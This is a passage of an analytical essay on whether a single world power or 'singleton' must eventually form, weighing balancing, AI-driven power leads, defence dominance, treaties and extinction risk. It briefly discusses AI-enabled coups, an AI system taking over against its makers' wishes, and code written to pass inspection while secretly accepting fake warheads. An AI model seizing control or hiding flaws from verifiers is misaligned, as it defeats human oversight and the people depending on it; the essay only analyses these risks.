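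By 2015, Wendt had also decided that the last step needed a further argument, because peaceful democracies might keep their sovereignty and choose not to use it for war. He argued that they would find this morally unstable. Supporters of democracy believe that those in power should answer to the people they affect, but nobody in Washington had to answer to the Iraqis for invading Iraq. This tension is real, but democracies have lived with it for a long time, and their voters are especially reluctant to give up the powers Wendt uses as examples, control of immigration and of the armed forces.

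Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objected to the claim that a world state is inevitable. Wendt is a leading constructivist, which means he thinks people's shared ideas shape what states do. Shannon argues that death is beyond the power of human will and social construction, but that almost everything else is within it, including whether a world state forms. This is a strong objection to Wendt, but a weak one to the absorbing-state argument, because premise 1 is true if a world state is possible in every century, even if it is never inevitable in any.

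Wendt's theory can still inform an estimate even if it is uncertain. Suppose someone gives it a one-in-five chance of being right and takes 150 years as its median time to unification. At a constant rate, the theory would then imply a 37% chance of unification per century, so it alone adds about 7 percentage points to their estimate for the next hundred years. This is slightly more than the limit from fifty centuries without unification and far less than the limit from two.

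### More than one theory

Jebari and Adler try not to depend on any single theory. They argue that the three main schools of international relations (realism, constructivism and liberalism) all offer reasons to expect a world system of governance. They draw on Wendt for the constructivist argument.

Realists hold that states seek security above all. Most have expected the world to stay divided, but the atomic bomb changed some minds. In 1947 James Burnham predicted either the destruction of civilisation or a world empire with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Deudney proposes a different remedy, in which states restrain one another through shared controls, so that nobody could use the most dangerous weapons without the agreement of several separate authorities.

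The liberal route is more gradual. Trade makes war more expensive and creates a demand for common rules. The founders of the European Coal and Steel Community pooled two materials needed for war partly so that France and Germany could not fight again. Robert Keohane argued that international institutions are harder to create than to maintain, so states tend to keep using the ones they have. Democracies rarely fight each other, so the spread of democracy should also help. Jebari and Adler think these processes reinforce one another and lead to a dense union of states.

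At most two of these four end points are singletons. Burnham's empire would be one, and Wendt's world state probably would be. Deudney's arrangement is designed to prevent anyone from gaining supreme control, and the liberal union leaves its members sovereign. Jebari and Adler can treat all four as equivalent because they are concerned with extinction risk. For the absorbing-state argument, however, a peaceful union of sovereign states is still a multipolar world. It might also delay a singleton, since states that feel safe have less reason to conquer or merge.

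The three schools also don't provide three independent sources of support. John Mearsheimer, one of the best-known realists, thinks there won't be a world government. In his view, international institutions serve the interests of powerful states, so states that care about their survival won't submit to them. Jebari and Adler note that liberals dispute this, but they don't argue the point further. They do answer his second objection, that oceans make it too hard to project enough force to rule the world, by pointing out that nuclear-powered navies, space-based systems, long-endurance drones and cyberattacks have made distance matter less. They are surely right about that, but states can also use weapons that cross oceans to deter rivals overseas.

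### Do states balance?

Mearsheimer's doubts rest on the older idea of the balance of power. When one state grows strong enough to threaten the others, they should join forces against it. If they always did so in time and with enough strength, the chance of unification by conquest would be close to zero.

Most of the evidence for balance-of-power theory came from modern Europe. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) studied eight cases from other times and places, covering more than 2,000 years, and found no general tendency toward balance. Some systems stayed divided for long periods, and others came under one dominant power. The companion volume by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), *The Balance of Power in World History*, covers cases including the Assyrian Near East, the rise of Rome and the Warring States of China, where Qin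 had conquered all six of its main rivals by 221 BC.

States may well resist a rising power and lose, so *balancing* doesn't guarantee a *balance* of power. The evidence counts mainly against balance. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a summary of a review essay in the journal World Politics, concludes that the stronger versions of the theory can't survive the evidence in four books on the subject. A weaker version might, if its defenders give up the prediction that the system as a whole will end up balanced.

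These cases show that conquest can unite a whole region of competing states, but not that it could unite the world. Rome and Qin never had to deal with each other, and neither faced nuclear weapons. In one respect the world may be easier to unite than a region, since no help can arrive from outside. Europe's balance of power depended on the United States in both world wars.

A simple game of conquest shows how balancing can be real and still fail in the end. Political scientists have programmed much richer games, from Stuart Bremer and Michael Mihalka's 1977 world of hexagonal states onward, but two powers with fifty provinces each are enough to see the point. They fight over one province at a time until one of them has all hundred. If each side always has an even chance of winning, this takes 2,500 fights on average. (Starting with ten equal powers instead of two, and fights between random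 pairs of survivors, raises the average only to 4,500.)

If the smaller power instead has a 55% chance of winning each fight, perhaps because neutral countries help it, the average number of fights before unification rises to about 1.1 million. Balancing has made unification 450 times slower, but one side still wins eventually, and the chance per fight does not fall over time. If the smaller power's chance of winning each fight is 52%, the average is about 15,500 fights, and at 60% it is nearly eight billion.

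The game overstates the effect of balancing. In the real world, the smaller side would hardly keep the same advantage when it was down to its last province, and conquered land usually strengthens the conqueror. But the spread from 15,500 to eight billion suggests why arguments about whether states balance can't settle the rate. Two historians could agree that states balance, and roughly how strongly, and still give estimates of the rate that differ by a factor of thousands.

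### A lead in AI

In the game, power moves one province at a time. In the real world, a sudden jump in power could put one side ahead of its rivals before they had time to combine against it. Recent work on AI is largely about this possibility.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill considers what would follow an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Even if no small group takes control, he expects one country or a coalition of allies to become far more powerful than everyone else, because capabilities would grow faster than exponentially and a small lead could soon become decisive.

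Suppose two countries are on the same path, with one six months ahead. Under ordinary exponential growth, with capability doubling every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. But if the doubling time shrinks to one month, the same six-month lead amounts to six doublings, and the leader is 64 times as capable, even though the follower hasn't slowed down or made a mistake.

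The leader may not keep this advantage for long. If growth runs into physical limits, the follower reaches the same limits six months later and the gap closes. So the leader would have to turn its temporary advantage into lasting control fairly quickly, against rivals who can see what is coming and may have nuclear weapons. Spying and copying would shorten the lead further. In Assadi's discussion of the same scenario, one country might gain enough of an advantage to conquer the world, or several might go through the acceleration at nearly the same time. He notes that economists are much more reluctant than futurists to predict such an acceleration, although some standard growth models allow it once machines can do all the work.

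MacAskill doesn't estimate the probability that a single dominant power will emerge, but he gives some of the inputs for an estimate. In 2025 he cited Metaculus forecasts of a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and 90% by 2100, on one definition. He thinks advanced AI would more likely than not lead to explosive technological progress. If "expect" means at least even odds that one country or coalition then pulls far ahead, the probability for this century is at least 22% (90% × 50% × 50%). This rough figure rests on one person's judgements, but it is well above what a steady rate over fifty centuries would allow.

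The figure is also for dominance, which isn't yet a singleton. A coalition of allies has several decision-making agencies at the top unless the allies merge or one of them can overrule the rest. A dominant country might be able to disarm everyone else but choose not to. MacAskill thinks it would probably take measures to protect its position, which could include preventing any rival from catching up.

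Economists have worried about concentration without assuming an explosion of this kind. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores a future in which human-level AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He points to the automation of mental work, the ease of using the same system all over the world, and the importance of AI to national security. But he calls this a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that matters because it would be so bad. MacAskill expects a large concentration of power if progress is fast enough. The two disagree mostly about how far ordinary limits on growth and power would hold.

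AI could also change who holds power inside the leading country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group might use AI to seize a state. Coups have always needed willing soldiers and officials, and a group whose AI systems could do those people's jobs would need far fewer of them. A coup in one country doesn't unite the world, but it could give a large technological lead to people with fewer scruples about using it and no parliament or army able to stop them. Assadi also mentions a stranger case, in which the AI system itself takes over against its makers' wishes. That too would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, provided nobody could challenge it.

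All of this would make unification more likely during one unusual period, but the absorbing-state argument depends on the chances continuing to add up afterwards. A 50% chance during the transition to advanced AI would add about as much to the cumulative hazard as 69 centuries at 1% each, but only once. If the world were still divided afterwards, the later chances would depend on what kind of division remained. MacAskill's Forethought essay includes one possibility in which they could become very small, because defence might become so much easier than attack that several powers could hold their positions indefinitely.

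## Could the chance of unification fall toward zero?

If defence became sufficiently easier than attack, a singleton might never form. But the chance of unification in each period would have to keep shrinking, fast enough for its sum over all future time to stay finite. If the chance levels off, even at a tiny value, a singleton still forms, but later. Strong defences, distance, deterrence and treaties could all make unification less likely, but the effect of most of them seems to level off.

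### Defence dominance

Under *defence dominance*, holding territory requires far fewer resources than seizing it, so even a weak power can keep what it has. MacAskill notes in his Forethought essay that conquest would then stop changing borders.

Assadi suggests a historical parallel. Farming peoples gradually displaced hunter-gatherers from the good land on the major continents. For a long time, though, they couldn't cross the ocean to remote islands such as the Andamans, so the sea protected the Andamanese as well as a strong army would have.

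It stopped doing so when ships improved, and other defensive advantages have ended too, including two that MacAskill himself mentions, castles and trench warfare. According to an NDU Press article (2021), medieval defenders had the advantage because castles were costly and difficult to capture, which depended on political, social and economic conditions as well as on building methods. Attackers recovered only after a wide range of changes, and the article argues that technology alone can't drive major shifts of this kind.

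MacAskill responds to the historical record by appealing to technological maturity, when nothing important is left to invent and so no new weapon can overturn the defence. This condition is demanding because defence has to be dominant before maturity as well as at it, and a single offensive breakthrough on the way could unite the world first. *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of Bostrom's book of the same name, describes such a case, in which several superintelligent systems share the world until a second technological transition gives one of them a decisive advantage. If the castle example is typical, maturity removes only some of the danger, because alliances, economies and beliefs could still change.

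Technological maturity also makes it harder to argue that the chance of conquest will keep falling, because it rules out new inventions that would lower the chance as well as those that would raise it. If a mature world has a one-in-a-million chance of unification per century, it may well have the same chance a billion years later. So defence dominance by itself most naturally leaves the chance at some level above zero.

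Given unlimited time, any floor above zero would eventually lead to unification, but a low enough floor might not matter in the time available. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution could plausibly last for trillions of years, until usable resources run out. One trillion years is ten billion centuries. Over that time, a floor of one in a million per century makes unification practically certain, but a floor of one in a trillion gives it a chance of only about 1%.

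Defence dominance also protects powers better when the world's resources are divided more evenly among them. If attacking takes ten times as many resources as defending, a power is fairly safe from a rival with five times its resources, but not from one with twenty times. Strong defences do nothing to stop one power from growing faster than the rest.

### War between galaxies

Space might give defenders a much larger advantage than castles did. Millidge (2025) analyses a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light years apart. Millidge assumes that two technologically mature civilisations of about equal strength each control one galaxy, and that known physics is roughly complete. Millidge considers three weapons.

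A laser beam would arrive without warning, since nothing travels faster than light. By combining the output of many stars, an attacker might deliver about 10^35 watts to a spot a few hundred kilometres across, enough to tear the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. (Millidge writes ten microseconds, but that would take about a hundred times as much power.) Aiming would be hard, because the attacker sees the target as it was 2.5 million years ago and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to get there. The attacker could predict where a star would be after those five million years, but not a space habitat that keeps changing course at random.

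Projectiles moving at nearly the speed of light could steer toward such habitats as they approached. But one travelling at 90% of light speed arrives more than a quarter of a million years after the light from its launch, so an alert defender has time to respond. A laser that blinds its sensors and pushes it slightly off course is enough to stop it, because the projectile will then almost certainly hit nothing.

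Invasion ships would face the most difficulty because they must slow down. Their exhaust would point at the defenders for perhaps thousands of years. The invaders would then have no supplies nearby when they fought an established civilisation.

Millidge concludes that an attacker would probably use more resources than the conquered galaxy was worth. An attack might still happen if the attacker hated the defender enough to accept the loss, or if the defender was a young civilisation that still kept everything around fixed stars. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, presenting the analysis for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, expects a stable patchwork in which each galaxy stays with whoever settled it first.

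These exceptions affect the chance of unification more than the typical case does. Young civilisations mature, so the risk to them adds a limited amount to the total. But if fanatical attackers keep appearing, and each has some fixed chance of success, however small, then the chance of unification again has a floor above zero.

*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, a forum essay, takes the opposite view of cosmic war. It argues that attackers would win, since a self-replicating probe could study any defence and redesign itself to beat it. Its author acknowledges that this is a minority view among people they have discussed it with. Most of the essay's examples are weapons of destruction, and a weapon that wipes out a galaxy doesn't give anyone control of it unless the threat alone makes the inhabitants surrender. So attackers could have the advantage in cosmic war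 without a singleton becoming much more likely.

Defenders may not have the advantage today. Goodman, in *Offensive Dominance in Space*, argues that better military technology, mobility and tracking currently favour the attacker in military space. Wiblin points out that humanity lacks nearly everything that protects Millidge's defenders, since it lives on one planet with a predictable orbit. Even if mature galaxies are almost impossible to conquer, their inhabitants first have to pass through a stage when conquest is easier.

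### Many colonies

Distance also makes joint rule difficult. A government on Earth would wait more than eight years for a reply from the nearest star, and more than a hundred thousand for one from the far side of the galaxy. It couldn't run a distant colony day to day or respond to a rebellion in time.

A singleton that formed before the colonists left could deal with the delays by sending its institutions with them. The forum essay proposes such a system of governance, which would spread ahead of the settlers or alongside them, perhaps through superintelligent systems that act independently but share the same aims. Delay is a much bigger obstacle to uniting colonies that are already independent. For this reason, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's Forethought report gives independent waves of colonists as an example of lock-in.

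The order of events therefore matters a great deal. The forum essay cites a median Metaculus forecast of 2248 for the launch of the first interstellar mission. MacAskill thinks widespread settlement could become possible surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion, because the Sun probably produces enough energy in a few minutes or hours to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way. The first launch wouldn't necessarily prevent unification, since faster ships could overtake early, slow ones and bring the settlers back under common rule, but that becomes harder as the colonies spread.

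A simple model shows how dispersal could keep unification from being certain. Suppose groups of colonists sometimes found new independent groups and sometimes absorb existing ones, one at a time. If founding is twice as frequent as absorption, a world that starts with ten groups has only about a 0.2% chance of ever falling to one. If founding is just 10% more frequent, the chance is 42%. With the same 10% difference but two hundred groups at the start, roughly the number of states today, the chance is about six in a billion. If absorption is at least as frequent as founding, unification is certain.

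This is the best case so far for permanent division, because the growing number of groups makes unification less and less likely. But it depends on there always being new territory to settle, and only a finite number of galaxies are within reach. Once colonists have settled them all, new groups can form only when old ones break up. If break-ups are then rarer than absorptions, the number of groups starts to fall, and nothing stops it from falling to one.

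The expansion of the universe might prevent unification. Assadi notes that in tens of billions of years it will cut groups of galaxies off from one another completely. The chance that one group conquers another will then be exactly zero. But gravity will still hold together the galaxies within each group, including the Milky Way and Andromeda, and powers that share a group can keep trying to unite it.

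Isolation can also create singletons under Bostrom's definition, which counts only rivals within reach. Suppose two galaxy groups each have one government. Neither government is a singleton while the groups can reach each other, but both become singletons once the expansion of the universe separates them, even though neither has conquered anything. Isolation does, however, permanently rule out a single authority over everything that humanity's descendants have settled.

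### Deterrence

Nuclear weapons can protect a state without making it hard to attack. The essayist Gwern writes that the only defence against nuclear bombs is to dig deep into the earth "and then even deeper than that". An attacker can easily destroy a city, but holds back because the victim could retaliate.

Nuclear deterrence lowers the chance of unification by conquest for as long as every major power can retaliate after a surprise attack. That ability could be lost if one side learns to find all of its rival's submarines or block nearly all of its missiles. Deterrence does not obviously get stronger with time, apart from any growth in the taboo against nuclear use, and each new generation of weapons is another chance for it to fail. So it seems to reduce the chance of conquest only to some level above zero, which could be fairly high before technological maturity. However, a failure of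 deterrence might cause widespread destruction without leaving anyone in control, in which case it wouldn't add to the chance of a singleton.

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence for AI called *mutual assured AI malfunction*. If one state's AI project looked like a bid for supremacy, its rivals would threaten to sabotage it, first with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with strikes on data centres. The threat is meant to prevent the sudden lead that makes unification seem likely this century. But rivals can only sabotage a project they can find and reach. If AI developers learn to use less computing power, or to spread the work over many small sites, a state could hide a dangerous project and the threat would no longer deter it.

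A different approach is to prevent large leads from building up. According to ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks that safe technological progress depends on protecting society from concentrated power, whether in the state, in corporations or in uncontrolled civil society. He proposes adversarial interoperability, which means building products that work with a dominant company's products without its permission. A similar practice between countries would shorten technological leads, but it would have to keep working forever, and a leading state has an obvious reason to stop it.

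### Treaties that machines enforce

Sovereign states struggle to make binding commitments. Assadi gives the example of two countries that agree the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving the first country 60% of whatever they are fighting over. But this would make the first country stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding more later.

AI might be able to hold both countries to the bargain. In MacAskill's account, a state that wanted to fix its constitution permanently could train an AGI to enforce it, store copies in many places, and periodically reload the original to check that the working versions hadn't drifted. Two states could do the same with a treaty. Every military and police AI in both countries would have to be loyal to the treaty, and each side would need to verify this in the other's systems. MacAskill thinks this would be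 possible in principle if researchers learned to read an AGI's goals from its internal workings.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that states with different values could design the enforcing system together and give it the military power it needs. Assadi calls such systems "treaty bots" and is less confident about them, because each side must trust software that its adversary helped to write.

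In 2015 the Underhanded C Contest, a competition for writing innocent-looking code that misbehaves, worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an arms-control organisation. Contestants wrote software for inspecting nuclear warheads before they were dismantled. The software had to look sound to expert judges but accept fake warheads, so that a state could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. The winning program changed the number of bytes it analysed during a real inspection, and so accepted an object with very little fissile material. An AGI would be far harder to check than this short program, particularly if it resembled today's neural networks, which even their builders understand poorly.

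If the treaty did work and the signatories kept adding independent copies of the enforcing system, the total chance of random failure could stay finite, as it did for the hard drives. Extra copies don't help against a flaw in the original, since every copy has it too. But a hidden flaw might not keep the chance of unification per century above some minimum either. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one side hid a way to take control, and no other danger. The chance of failure is then at most 10% for all time, because the flaw was either there from the start or never will be.

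This makes a verified treaty the most promising way to keep the total finite. The treaty has to ban peaceful merger as well as conquest, bind newcomers such as colonies founded after the signing, and never expire. MacAskill expects states to want some AGI-enforced treaties, but not necessarily indefinite ones. A treaty that lasts a million years only postpones any later chance of unification.

### Takeover without invasion

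Strong defences and deterrence make invasion unattractive, but a power that nobody can invade may still fall to a coup by people who want to join a neighbour, or its citizens may come to prefer the neighbour's way of life. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members, who faced no invading army, lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier.

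Territory can also change hands peacefully. MacAskill allows that the owners of star systems might trade them or give them away. The conquest game with a hundred provinces works the same way whether provinces are conquered or sold. If ownership shifts at random with no tendency either way, and owners will part with even their last system, one of them eventually holds everything.

A long-standing balance of power can also collapse quickly. *Collections* (2023), a blog post that uses Rome's rise in Italy as an example, explains that most states have an interest in opposing the leading power while they can still contain it. Once they can't, each does better by joining the leader and hoping to keep some autonomy as a client. If the leader stumbles, opposing it becomes the better choice again. Centuries of successful balancing therefore don't guarantee that the next failure will be small.

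To rule out these routes, each power would have to secure itself from within. MacAskill thinks individual countries could use AGI to make their own constitutions permanent even without a dominant world power, and those constitutions could forbid merging with other countries. That would make permanent division much more plausible, but each government would have to be about as resistant to coups and changes of mind as a permanent singleton.

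Premises 2 and 3 are in tension, because if AGI could make a world government last forever, it could probably do the same for ten separate governments. A world government would have the advantage of facing no outside rivals, but division would last as long as any two of the ten stayed independent. Anyone who argues that AGI would make a singleton permanent therefore has to explain why rival powers wouldn't use it first to make their independence permanent.

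### Is permanent division a singleton?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman responded to the idea of a vanishing chance by arguing that a world that permanently avoids states that were once likely has already stabilised. This is hard to fault as a claim about stability.

The stabilisation can be gradual, though, locking the world into division without any treaty, discovery or war to mark the change. In the world whose chance of unification in century k is 1/(k+1)^2, the chance of ever uniting starts at 1/2. If that world is still divided after ten centuries, the chance is 1/12, and after a hundred it is 1/102.

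But the reply supports the singleton argument only if the stabilised order is itself a singleton. It might qualify, because Bostrom defines the term broadly. Besides the self-enforcing moral code, he counts even a superintelligent machine that guarantees security in the background while staying nearly undetectable. In his view, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, so one test is whether the order could stop a ruinous race that every participant would like to end but nobody dares to leave.

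| Lasting order | Could it stop such a race? | Singleton? |
|---|---|---|
| Stalemate behind strong defences | No, unless the powers reach some further agreement | No |
| AI-enforced ban on one type of weapon | Only a race for that weapon | Probably not |
| AI-enforced treaty that controls all armed forces and settles every major dispute | Yes | Probably |
| Moral code that coordinates the whole world | Yes | Yes |

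Even a permanent stalemate fails the test, because two powers that can't conquer each other might still race to use up the unclaimed galaxies. Good defences let a society ignore its competitors but don't help it reach agreement with them. Assadi likewise treats strong defensive advantage as separate from both world government and multilateral coordination.

Limited agreements are harder to classify. Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who in the 1970s limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them, and moved along one spot each day. They monitored and enforced the rules themselves. A worldwide arrangement like this would solve one problem with nobody in charge, but it would count as a singleton only if it solved most of the important coordination problems.

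Counting the stalemate as a singleton, because it is a stable world order that nobody can overturn, would make the argument's conclusion true by definition. "Singleton" would then mean any order that lasts, and the claim that one will eventually form would mean only that the world will eventually settle into something lasting. A trillion-year stalemate among ten hostile powers would confirm that claim as well as a world government would, so it would no longer imply that anyone ends up in charge.

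The broad definition does help the argument deal with treaties against unification. Such a treaty would be most likely to prevent unification for good if its enforcers controlled every army and could settle any major dispute, but signing it would probably count as unification by agreement. A weaker treaty would keep the signatories independent but leave them more ways to unite later.

The absorbing-state argument doesn't show that a singleton would eventually form in a world of several well-defended powers, far apart, each with a constitution that forbids merger. Nobody coordinates these powers, so they are not already a singleton. If their chance of uniting stays near one in a trillion per century, they will probably still be divided when their resources run out.

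## What else could happen first?

A divided world might reach a different absorbing state first and never unite. Humanity could die out, or its powers could become permanently unable to absorb one another, for instance because they have defences that nobody can break.

Suppose that in each century a divided world has a chance s of uniting, a chance x of going extinct and a chance f of becoming permanently divided. To unite in century n, it must first get through n − 1 centuries without any of the three, so the chance of that is (1 − s − x − f)^(n−1) × s. Adding this up over all centuries gives the chance that a singleton comes first:

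s / (s + x + f).

If the rates per century are 0.5% for unification, 0.3% for extinction and 0.2% for permanent division, they total 1%. After 459 centuries, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the three has happened, but the chance that a singleton comes first is only 50%, compared with 30% for extinction and 20% for permanent division. Constant rates therefore make it nearly certain that some permanent outcome will arrive, but not that it will be a singleton.

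The odds depend only on the ratio between the rates. For a singleton to be 99% likely, unification has to be 99 times as likely per century as extinction and permanent division combined. This is a much stronger requirement than a rate of unification that stays above zero. If unification is very slow, even natural extinction might come first. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used past catastrophes and the survival of other mammals to estimate that natural extinction risk is below one in 870,000 per year (cited in Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024, *Existential Risk and Growth*). If the true risk were at that limit and the chance of unification were one in a million per century, a singleton would come first less than 1% of the time.

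### Old civilisations are mostly unified

The outcome looks different if we consider only the civilisations that survive. Suppose many civilisations all start out divided. Each century, a divided civilisation has a 0.5% chance of uniting and a 0.5% chance of going extinct, while a unified one is perfectly safe.

| Centuries elapsed | Still divided | Unified | Extinct | Unified share of survivors |
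|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 37% | 32% | 32% | 46% |
| 459 | 1% | 49.5% | 49.5% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 50% | 50% | 99.99% |

Only half of these civilisations ever unite, but nearly all the very old ones are unified because the others have died out. It can therefore be true that our descendants will almost certainly live under a singleton if they are still around in 100,000 years, but false that they will almost certainly live under one at all. A civilisation that is still young and divided has a 50% chance of uniting, however many of the oldest ones are unified.

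Permanent division weakens the effect if divided worlds are as safe as a singleton. With the earlier rates of 0.5%, 0.3% and 0.2%, about 71% of worlds that survive for a very long time would be unified and the rest permanently divided. If permanently divided worlds kept their 0.3% extinction risk, the unified share would be 97% after a thousand centuries and would keep rising.

The argument can work even if a singleton is no safer than a divided world. In the table, 1% of divided worlds disappear each century, half through extinction and half through unification. As long as a singleton's own extinction risk is below 1% per century, the unified share of survivors still approaches 100%, though few civilisations of either kind would be left by then. If the singleton's risk were 2%, the unified share would level off at a third.

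### Is a singleton safer?

Jebari and Adler expect world governance to reduce extinction risk by preventing wars between great powers, ending arms races and making it easier to cooperate against shared dangers. They mention the Soviet bioweapons programme, which could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox and accidentally released anthrax in 1979. They think world governance makes the next centuries and perhaps millennia survivable, but they don't extend this claim to a billion years.

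Robin Hanson expects a world government in the long run but has warned that it could commit a kind of collective suicide. He compares it to a person whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when the mood turns suicidal. To live for 83 years, this person needs about a thousand months without such a mood. A government would need 12 trillion such months to last a trillion years. For even odds of lasting that long, its monthly risk would have to be below about one in 17 trillion.

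If several powers share the world, one can destroy itself and leave the others alive, provided its weapons can't kill everybody, but under a single government there may be no others to survive. A government is made up of many people, though, and a suicidal mood might have to last through several elections before anyone acted on it. Most communities that killed themselves in the past had recently lost a battle, and a singleton has no rival to lose to. It could also destroy the most dangerous weapons, though it would need to keep some force to prevent challenges.

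If a world government killed itself about as often as individual people do, at roughly 13 per 100,000 a year, it would have a 26% chance of lasting 10,000 years. Its extinction risk would be about 1.3% per century, enough to limit the unified share of very old survivors in the table to about 60%. Nobody knows whether this rate is close to right, but over a trillion years even a low rate would be enough for Hanson's warning to hold.

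### Will the danger pass in a divided world?

Extinction risk might also fall before any singleton forms, which could make a singleton much more likely. If the world has a 1% chance of uniting and a 20% chance of going extinct each century, a singleton comes first only about 5% of the time. If the extinction risk starts at 20% but halves every century, this rises to about 65%. The chance can't exceed 80% in either case, because a fifth of these worlds go extinct in the first century.

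Many people who think extinction risk is high today expect it to fall sharply within a few centuries. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts this in *High risk, low reward* (2023). He points out that the fall would have to come soon to matter much. If the risk is 20% per century, humanity's chance of surviving is 64% over two centuries, 11% over ten, and about one in 70,000 over fifty. He also notes that people usually think the risk is high because new technology is powerful, which suggests that the risk could keep rising.

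Thorstad thinks the appeal to humanity's growing wisdom lacks detail. He also doubts that space settlement would help much, because it would mainly protect against natural disasters. Toby Ord estimates the total existential risk over the next century at one in six, and the risk from natural causes at one in ten thousand. A Mars colony would offer little protection from an engineered pandemic or a hostile AI system that could take over the Earth. Distance might protect people spread over many star systems, but settlement on that scale is millennia away.

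Thorstad thinks greater unity would help by a factor of twenty at most. A country with 5% of the world's population already has reason to protect that many people, and a government that cared about everybody would have only twenty times as many to protect. For China, with about 17%, the increase would be about sixfold. Jebari and Adler reply that the main benefit of world governance is an end to wars and arms races, and that the size of this benefit doesn't depend on how many people a government cares about. This seems right, although it doesn't show how large the benefit would be. Thorstad also leaves aside the possibility that AI will put civilisation under a single entity able to manage the risks, because it raises too many questions for one paper, so his doubts apply most directly to a world that stays divided.

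Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason why risk might fall even if every new technology makes the world more dangerous. In their main model, technology sets the most that society can consume, and society can give up part of this for safety. If A is the level of technology and c is the share that people actually consume, consumption is A × c and the yearly risk is proportional to

A^α × c^β,

where α is above zero and β is larger than both α and 1. Technology raises the risk, but consuming a smaller share lowers it more than proportionally.

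Suppose α is 1 and β is 2, and technology improves sixteenfold while the share consumed falls to an eighth. People then consume twice as much as before, but the risk is only a quarter as large (16 × 1/64). If technology grows by 2% a year, this takes about 140 years. If society repeats this every 140 years, the risk falls to a quarter of its previous level each time, so humanity has some chance of never destroying itself.

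Society might choose such a path because, as people get richer, they value extra consumption less and have more to lose. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, a planner who weighs consumption against safety will accept more risk at first and then reduce it towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with the idea that pollution rises and then falls as countries grow richer.

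In the latest version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) add that stopping technological progress isn't safe if dangerous technology already exists. A world that stopped inventing things might keep today's extinction risk forever. In that case, if the chance of unification were also constant, the formula s / (s + x + f) would apply exactly. But growth doesn't guarantee safety either. In the 2020 version, Aschenbrenner found that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises strongly with the scale of the economy and the returns to research diminish rapidly.

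Thorstad criticised this early version for treating consumption, rather than technology, as the source of risk. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's newer model, technology raises the risk directly, and they think the model withstands his criticism. Thorstad also doubted that real societies would spend enough on safety, and that objection is harder to answer for a divided world. A country that pays to reduce extinction risk gets only part of the benefit, so each would prefer the others to pay. A singleton would be closer to the planner in the model. The model may therefore be a better description of how a unified world becomes safe than of how a divided one does.

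If divided powers made themselves safe, they might also make unification less likely. Arms control that stops them from destroying one another could also stop them from conquering one another. In that case s and x would both drop, and the odds of a singleton could rise or fall.

### How much time is there?

So far we have assumed that the process has unlimited time. If unification has a constant yearly rate r and nothing else can end the process first, the chance of a singleton within T years is 1 − e^(−rT). Over a billion years, a rate of one in a million per year makes a singleton practically certain. At one in a billion the chance is about 63%, and at one in a hundred billion it is about 1%.

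How much time the world has depends on where people live. Tarsney estimates in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that the Sun could make the Earth uninhabitable in about 500 million years at the earliest. The Sun will leave its main stable phase in about 5 billion years, and the last stars will burn out in about 100 trillion.

| Time available | One in a million per year | One in a billion per year | One in a hundred billion per year |
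|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million years | 100% | 39% | 0.5% |
| 1 billion years | 100% | 63% | 1% |
| 5 billion years | 100% | 99% | 5% |
| 100 trillion years | 100% | 100% | 100% |

(The figures of 100% are rounded, but the chance of avoiding a singleton is tiny in each case.)

When other outcomes compete, the chance of a singleton within the available time T is s / (s + x + f) × (1 − e^(−(s+x+f)T)). More time raises only the second factor, so the chance can't exceed the first. If s, x and f are 0.5%, 0.3% and 0.2% per century, the chance is about 32% after a hundred centuries and never exceeds 50%.

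Human extinction might not rule out a singleton, though. Tarsney considers whether another intelligent species could evolve on Earth after humans die out, or a civilisation could arrive from elsewhere. Bostrom's hypothesis is about Earth-originating intelligent life, so a singleton formed by a new species on Earth would count. If ten species in turn each had a 50% chance of forming one, the chance that at least one would succeed is 99.9%. But the rate at which replacements appear is very uncertain. Tarsney thinks it is safe to assume only that it is no higher than one in a million per year.

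Tarsney mainly wants to estimate how long the effects of a present action will last. In the example, a philanthropist can spend a million dollars either on public health now or on making civilisation slightly more likely to survive the next thousand years. Suppose the second choice saves civilisation, but a different catastrophe destroys it ten thousand years later. From then on, the philanthropist's choice makes no difference. It also stops mattering if civilisation dies out and a new one takes its place. Tarsney adds the rates of all such events to get a single rate r, so the chance that the choice still makes a difference after t years is e^(−rt).

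Tarsney finds that, on cautious assumptions, spending on survival is better than spending on public health if humanity settles the stars and r is below about 1.35 in ten thousand per year. If humanity stays on Earth, r has to be below about 1.2 in a hundred million per year.

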